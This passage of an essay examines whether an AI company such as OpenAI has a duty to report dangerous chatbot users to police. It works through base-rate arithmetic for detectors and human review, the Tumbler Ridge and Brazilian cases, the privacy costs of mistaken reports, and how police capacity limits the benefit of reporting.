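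Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* says that local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report might have told them something decisive or added little to what they knew. On the view that ability requires a guarantee of success, OpenAI was unable to prevent the killings, because the police might have done nothing. Under the European court's "real prospect" test, that uncertainty would not have excused OpenAI.

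But OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" describes how likely the harm is and how soon it will come, not the chance of success, so in the schema it belongs to the default clause. The word "imminent" also fixes the period over which staff count the risk. Suppose a user has a 0.2 chance of attacking somebody in the next eight months, spread evenly over that time. The chance of an attack in any one week is then about 0.006. Staff who look one week ahead will decide every week that nothing is imminent, as the robot did each morning with the loose rail.

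Banning the account may not have reduced the danger either. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. A ban stops someone from using one account, but staff then can't see the danger grow unless they link that account to the new one.

In September 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the decision not to tell the police. Sharma (2026) stresses in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the claims are untested and that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The therapist in the Tarasoff case had examined one patient, while a company like OpenAI has to identify a few dangerous people among an enormous number of users.

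### One dangerous user in every hundred flagged

To see how hard that is, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them are dangerous, meaning that each will kill one person unless somebody intervenes. A detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Staff then read the flagged conversations and pass on 90 per cent of the dangerous users they review and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

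| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| all users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| flagged by the detector | 990 | 99,999 | about 1% |
| passed on by staff | 891 | about 1,000 | about 47% |

The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, and a flag makes a user almost a thousand times more likely to be dangerous. Yet about 99 of every 100 flagged users are harmless, because so few users are dangerous to begin with.

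Now suppose the company has no staff to read conversations and must decide whether to report everyone the detector flags. A report to the police stops half of the dangerous people it names. Reporting all the flagged users would therefore prevent about 495 deaths. Whether the company has a duty to do this depends on how it counts:

- *For each user, with θ at 0.1.* A flagged user has about a 0.01 chance of killing someone, which is below θ. The default clause fails, so the company has no duty to report anybody.
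- *For the harm "somebody is killed", with θ at 0.1.* This harm is certain if the company does nothing, so the default clause is satisfied. But it remains practically certain after every possible report, because the detector missed ten dangerous users and the police will fail to stop hundreds more. The company counts as unable to prevent the harm and has no duty.
- *For each user, with a minimum reduction of 0.2 expected deaths.* One report prevents about 0.005 expected deaths, so the company has no duty.
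- *For all users together, with the same minimum.* The reports prevent 495 expected deaths, so the company has a duty.

Three of these four rules allow the company to let 495 people die whom it could have saved. Under the last, it has a duty to act, but that rule doesn't account for the roughly 100,000 people the company would report by mistake, or about 200 for each death prevented.

If staff read the flagged conversations before the company reports them, it makes about 1,900 reports and prevents about 446 deaths, with only about two mistaken reports for each death prevented. Each report prevents about 0.24 expected deaths, so the company has a duty to report even if it considers each user separately and requires a reduction of at least 0.2.

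The duty to report thus arises only after somebody has read the conversation. But on the per-user count, reading one flagged conversation prevents fewer than 0.005 expected deaths, so the company would have no duty to read it and might never learn that it ought to report someone. Different kinds of action should therefore have different minimums. A 1 per cent chance that a user will kill somebody is a good reason to spend ten minutes reading, even if it is a poor reason to send police to the user's door. OpenAI's procedure follows this approach, with each more intrusive step requiring stronger evidence.

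In this example, review lets through 99 dangerous users whom the detector had caught, which leads to about 50 deaths. It also requires strangers to read the conversations of 100,000 harmless people. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the law professor Michael Geist compares monitoring chatbots with asking Google to monitor emails and report on them, and warns that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy.

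After an attack, people want a more sensitive detector. Suppose engineers lower this one's threshold so that it flags 99.9 per cent of the dangerous users, but also 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It then flags nine more dangerous people and about 400,000 more harmless ones. After review with the same error rates, the change prevents about four more deaths and causes about 4,000 more mistaken reports, or 1,000 for each additional death prevented. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on that ratio, not on the new average of only about 11 mistaken reports per death prevented across all reports.

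### What a mistaken report does

A referral can lead to the arrest of the person it names, as happened in a case in Brazil. MDZ's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, which republishes reporting by the BBC, describes a 36-year-old farmer who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. He wrote about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking other people, in messages the police regard as plans. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and the police arrested him on 19 June 2026. They thought he meant to kill the boy before the 20th.

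He spent 54 days in custody and was released because the investigation had been delayed. He still has to wear an electronic tag and may not contact his son. At the time of the report, prosecutors had brought no charges and the inquiry was continuing. The police found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances on his property, and say their findings there corroborated the information OpenAI had given them. He denies intending to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

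The referral may have saved a child's life, or a man may have lost eight weeks of his life over things he would never have done. The arrest makes it harder to find out which, because it removed his opportunity to act. A robot that never calls the lifeguard gets no evidence that the lifeguard would have come. A company that successfully reports people has the reverse problem, because it can't observe what they would have done if it hadn't reported them.

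The published totals don't help much in judging whether OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement prevent harm. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say in its announcement how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, citing the Brazilian case. We can't tell from the total how many referrals prevented harm, and judging them would take estimates of how many were mistaken and how many dangerous users the company missed. OpenAI has promised a report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't said whether the report will include such figures.

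### A duty that recurs all day

Ordinary duties of rescue are appealing partly because emergencies are rare. Someone who passes a drowning child once in her life should obviously ruin her shoes to save him. If a child fell into the pond every ten minutes, each rescue would still require only a small sacrifice, but a duty to carry out every one would leave her no time for anything else.

Her duty then depends on whether we count costs separately or keep a running total. If we count them separately, no single rescue is ever costly enough to excuse her. If we keep a running total, she may stop once she has done her share, even though the next child needs her as much as the first did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula compares the costs of particular actions, so we would have to apply it to her whole way of life to set a limit on the running total. A running total seems right for a person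 because it protects her ability to lead a life of her own, though it doesn't excuse somebody who has so far rescued nobody.

An automated system meets possible emergencies all the time, but this limit restricts its duties much less. If staff spend ten minutes on each of the 101,000 flagged conversations, the work takes about 17,000 hours, or about a year for ten people. A company with 100 million users can presumably afford that. The heavier burdens fall on the users, who have never agreed to bear them and get no relief when the company has done its share.

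Those harms grow with repetition. A company that screens everyone daily applies the detector's 0.1 per cent error rate 365 times a year. If the errors were independent, about 31 per cent of harmless users, or over 30 million people, would be flagged at least once in a year. Real errors are probably not independent. A novelist who writes about murders may set off the detector every week, while most people never do. Fewer people would then be flagged, but the same harmless people would come under suspicion repeatedly.

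A running total of these burdens on users is still useful for deciding whom to help first. If staff have time for only 10,000 of the 101,000 flagged conversations, they should start with those where reading is likely to prevent the most harm. The cut-off would then depend on the length of the queue, so a user whose messages would get attention in a quiet week might get none in a busy one, even if the danger and the company's ability to deal with that one case were the same. Staffing would set this limit, and the company could change it by hiring more people.

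Attempting many rescues can also make each one less likely to succeed. Suppose the police have time to follow up only 10,000 reports. If the company sends them all 101,000 flagged names and they pick at random, they reach about 98 dangerous people and prevent about 49 deaths. If it sends only the 1,900 or so names its staff have passed on, the police can follow up every one and prevent about 446 deaths. A company that considers each user separately would miss this effect, because one more report takes up hardly any police time. The estimate that a report about a dangerous person works half the time was a prediction about the police, and it holds only while the company reports few enough people for them to respond.
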